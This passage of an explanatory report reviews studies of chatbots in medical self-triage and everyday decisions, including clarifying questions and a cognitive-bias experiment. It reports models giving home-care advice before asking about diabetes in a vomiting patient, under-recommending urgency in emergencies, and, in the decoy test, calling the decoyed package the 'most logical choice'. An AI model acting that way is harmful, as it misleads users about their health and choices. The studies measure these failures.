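The second loss happened because good and bad suggestions came mixed together. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and 34% of these were correct. Participants listed 1.33 conditions, of which 39% were correct, so they did little better than picking from the chatbot's suggestions at random. One participant explained their choice by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident". Part of this loss comes from the scoring, which counted an answer as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list and so favoured whoever named more conditions.

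### Have newer models closed the gap?

Bean and colleagues collected their data in 2024, and much stronger models have since replaced the three they tested. Several studies from 2026 examine what newer models do with a patient's message, but most use written cases or scripted patients. Bean and colleagues found that this is a poor substitute for real users. When GPT-4o played the patients, it named a relevant condition 61% of the time, and the scenarios it did well on were not the ones real people did well on.

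In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026) gave 60 written cases to ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's tool for health questions. According to *CARE-Bench* (2026), it recommended too little urgency in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8% of cases that needed only home care. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) object that the test was run like an exam, in which the model had to choose between four letters and couldn't ask questions. They tried five newer models on some of the same cases, and these did 6.4 percentage points better with messages written as a patient would write them. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, published in November 2026, compared three models' answers to patients' questions about breathing problems. GPT-5.5 gave the best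 answers, but it and the other two models all sometimes recommended too little urgency.

Newer models still tend to give advice before they have the facts. In *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) sent the opening messages of four scripted patients to three current models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. One patient wrote, "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisning." This patient had diabetes and had skipped an insulin injection, so the vomiting could have been a sign of a life-threatening complication. All three models gave home-care advice for an upset stomach, and none asked about long-term illness or regular medication. They accepted the patient's framing of the problem, as a chatbot might accept a user's view that their sister doesn't care about them because she forgot their birthday.

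In 9 of 12 first replies across the four cases, the models recommended home care before the patient had answered any questions. When Hua and colleagues instructed the models to ask questions first, no first reply did this. But asking helps only if the questions include the right one, and even with the instruction, only one of the three models asked the vomiting patient about illness or medication straight away. With only four cases and one run of each, these counts illustrate the problem more than they estimate how often it occurs.

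Better evidence on asking follow-up questions comes from people with real symptoms. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 13,917 users of the Fitbit health app to five versions of an agent built on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. One version let the user lead the conversation, as ordinary chatbots do, while the other four asked follow-up questions to get more information. Among participants who later reported a diagnosis from a health professional, the agent's five suggestions included that diagnosis in 78% of cases when it asked the standard questions that medical students learn, and in 72% when it chose its own, a difference that could be chance. All four versions that asked follow-up questions were more accurate than the user-led one, by about 28% on average.

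Interviewing users can therefore recover much of the information they leave out. But Breda and colleagues measured the agent's diagnoses, not what people did next. Someone who receives five possible diagnoses still has to decide which to act on, and the Oxford participants did this poorly with only two or three.

*Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, by Kopka, Wang and colleagues, measured people's decisions before and after they used one of two tools. A symptom-assessment app raised the share of correct decisions from 53.2% to 64.5%, while a chatbot left it essentially unchanged (54.8% before and 54.2% after). Such apps usually ask a series of questions and end with a single recommendation, which would address both losses. This is a likely explanation for the app's better result, but not a certain one, because the two tools also differ in other ways.

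It is therefore still unclear whether the gap has closed for the newest models. They have more medical knowledge and will interview a patient when instructed to, but these studies don't show that people who use them choose the right care more often than people who use a search engine.

### People check less after answering questions

Patients seem to like a chatbot that asks questions. In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) had 130 people discuss a health question of their own with an ordinary chatbot and with one designed to ask for context. Participants found the chatbot that asked for context more helpful and better suited to their situation, but they were no more inclined to choose it for a future question. It also mattered where the questions appeared. In an earlier round of interviews, the chatbot put its questions in or after long answers, and only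 one person in ten answered them directly. Some didn't notice the questions, and one thought they were rhetorical.

However, people who have answered a chatbot's questions may trust its answer too readily. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, gave 180 people everyday tasks such as choosing a smart lock that someone could install within a week. Half first answered two questions about their preferences, such as whether they wanted to install the lock themselves. Everyone then received three prepared answers, two of which broke one of the stated requirements. For example, an answer might recommend a lock that people could install themselves but that would take two weeks to arrive.

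| Outcome | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reading an answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who had answered questions felt the chatbot understood them better. They accepted more right answers and more wrong ones, so they were less demanding overall but about as good as the others at telling the two apart. Some of this was reasonable, because the answers they received followed the preferences they had just stated, while the other group's followed preferences picked at random.

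That explanation fits another result less well. Among people who had answered questions, 60% accepted a faulty answer when the fault was in a part of the task that a question had covered, compared with 43% when it was elsewhere. They also pointed out the fault less often when a question had covered that part (23% compared with 37%). People seem to have assumed that the chatbot had dealt with installation because they had told it how they wanted to install the lock. The chatbot had interpreted their preference correctly, but the rest of its answer could still be wrong.

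### Four biases, with and without a chatbot

In a medical scenario, the person may lack a fact or fail to mention one. In many textbook reasoning errors, people have all the facts they need and still choose badly. BIT's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) reports an experiment on four such errors by the Behavioural Insights Team, a research company that began as a unit of the British government. In August 2025, 3,793 adults in the UK and the United States each faced all four:

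- The decoy effect: adding a clearly worse option makes a similar but better one more attractive. People chose between an online magazine subscription for $59 and a print and online one for $125. Half also saw a decoy, the print edition alone for $125.
- Sunk costs: people stick with a choice because of money they can't get back. A club has booked a hotel room for a meeting, and then a library offers a better room free. Half learned that the club had already paid $300, and half that it had paid a $30 deposit.
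- Outcome bias: people judge a decision by how it turned out. A taxi driver takes the route that makes 11% of drivers late instead of the one that makes 15% late. Half learned that the passenger caught the flight, and half that the passenger missed it.
- Anchoring: an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards it. People said whether more or fewer than a random number of babies are born in the United States each day, then estimated the true figure, which is about 9,900. The random number was 100 for half of them and 50,000 for the rest.

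BIT randomly assigned people to four conditions. One group had no AI, and another could consult a chatbot running on Gemini 2.5 Flash. A third had to send the chatbot at least one message before answering. The fourth also had to consult it, but BIT had told this version to prompt reflection with questions such as "What are we assuming is true here from the start?" and not to give answers. The table shows how far the decoy, the larger payment, the missed flight or the higher number shifted people's answers. A smaller shift means less bias.

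| Bias and measure | No AI | AI on request | AI required | AI that prompts reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy: fewer people choosing the $59 subscription | 10 points | 18 points | 30 points | 17 points |
| Sunk costs: more people keeping the hotel | 29 points | 23 points | 16 points | 24 points |
| Outcome bias: more people switching to the worse route | 32 points | 26 points | 10 points | 25 points |
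| Anchoring: rise in the median estimate | 24,000 births | 10,000 births | 2,000 births | 20,000 births |

The chatbot that people had to consult substantially reduced three of the four biases and tripled the fourth, the decoy effect, and all four changes were statistically significant. The optional chatbot clearly reduced only anchoring and increased the decoy effect. The reflective chatbot did not significantly reduce any of the four.

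The decoy result shows that an adviser can identify a bias and still reinforce it. When the decoy was present, the chatbot correctly explained that it pushes people towards the full $125 package, then recommended that package as the "most logical choice". When the decoy was absent, the chatbot sometimes warned that the higher price was a trick, which steered people towards the cheaper option. Both pieces of advice increased the difference the decoy made to people's choices.

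Some of the 29-point difference in the sunk-cost test was sensible. People who had paid only the deposit would owe another $270 if they kept the hotel, while those who had paid $300 would owe nothing more. The library was the better choice for both groups, but the first group had this extra reason to choose it.

Many participants also dropped out. About 94% of those without AI finished, compared with 70% of those who had to consult the chatbot and 65% of those who had to consult the reflective version. BIT calculated that, in the worst case, these dropouts could greatly weaken or even reverse some of the results. The comparison between the two compulsory chatbots is more reliable, because participants dropped out of both groups at similar rates.

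### Asking, prompting reflection and giving an answer

An interviewing chatbot asks questions to collect facts so that it can give better advice, while a reflective one asks them to help users reach the answer with what they already know. Reflection could hardly help people estimate the number of births, because most people don't know it. The chatbot that gave answers largely removed anchoring by supplying a figure. Among people who had seen the number 100, the median estimate was nearly 9,000 with this chatbot, compared with about 600 without AI. This is the same kind of benefit as the small gain in accuracy on economic tasks with a correct answer.

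Reflection should have helped most with the taxi routes, where participants could see the 11% and the 15% on the screen. But the reflective chatbot reduced outcome bias by only about 7 points, which could be chance, while direct advice reduced it by 22. Some people may need an adviser to tell them that one missed flight doesn't change the odds. Participants may also have had little patience for open-ended questions in a survey about imaginary journeys, and might think harder about a choice of their own.

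The reflective chatbot did affect people's answers to a moral question. BIT asked whether it is acceptable to kill one person to save five, either by switching a train to another track or by pushing a man in front of it. Most people accept the first and reject the second. The reflective chatbot narrowed the gap between the two by about 14 points, while the others had no significant effect. BIT suggests that it led people to notice what the cases have in common. Greater consistency isn't necessarily better judgement, since there are respectable reasons to treat pushing someone differently from switching the train.

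One argument for prompting reflection is that it might teach people to reason better on their own. To test this, BIT took the chatbots away and gave everyone two new problems: a choice of gym memberships that included a decoy, and a decision about a cinema ticket already paid for. The groups did not differ significantly in either bias, even though some people had just followed good advice about the meeting room and others had been asked by the chatbot to think that problem through themselves.
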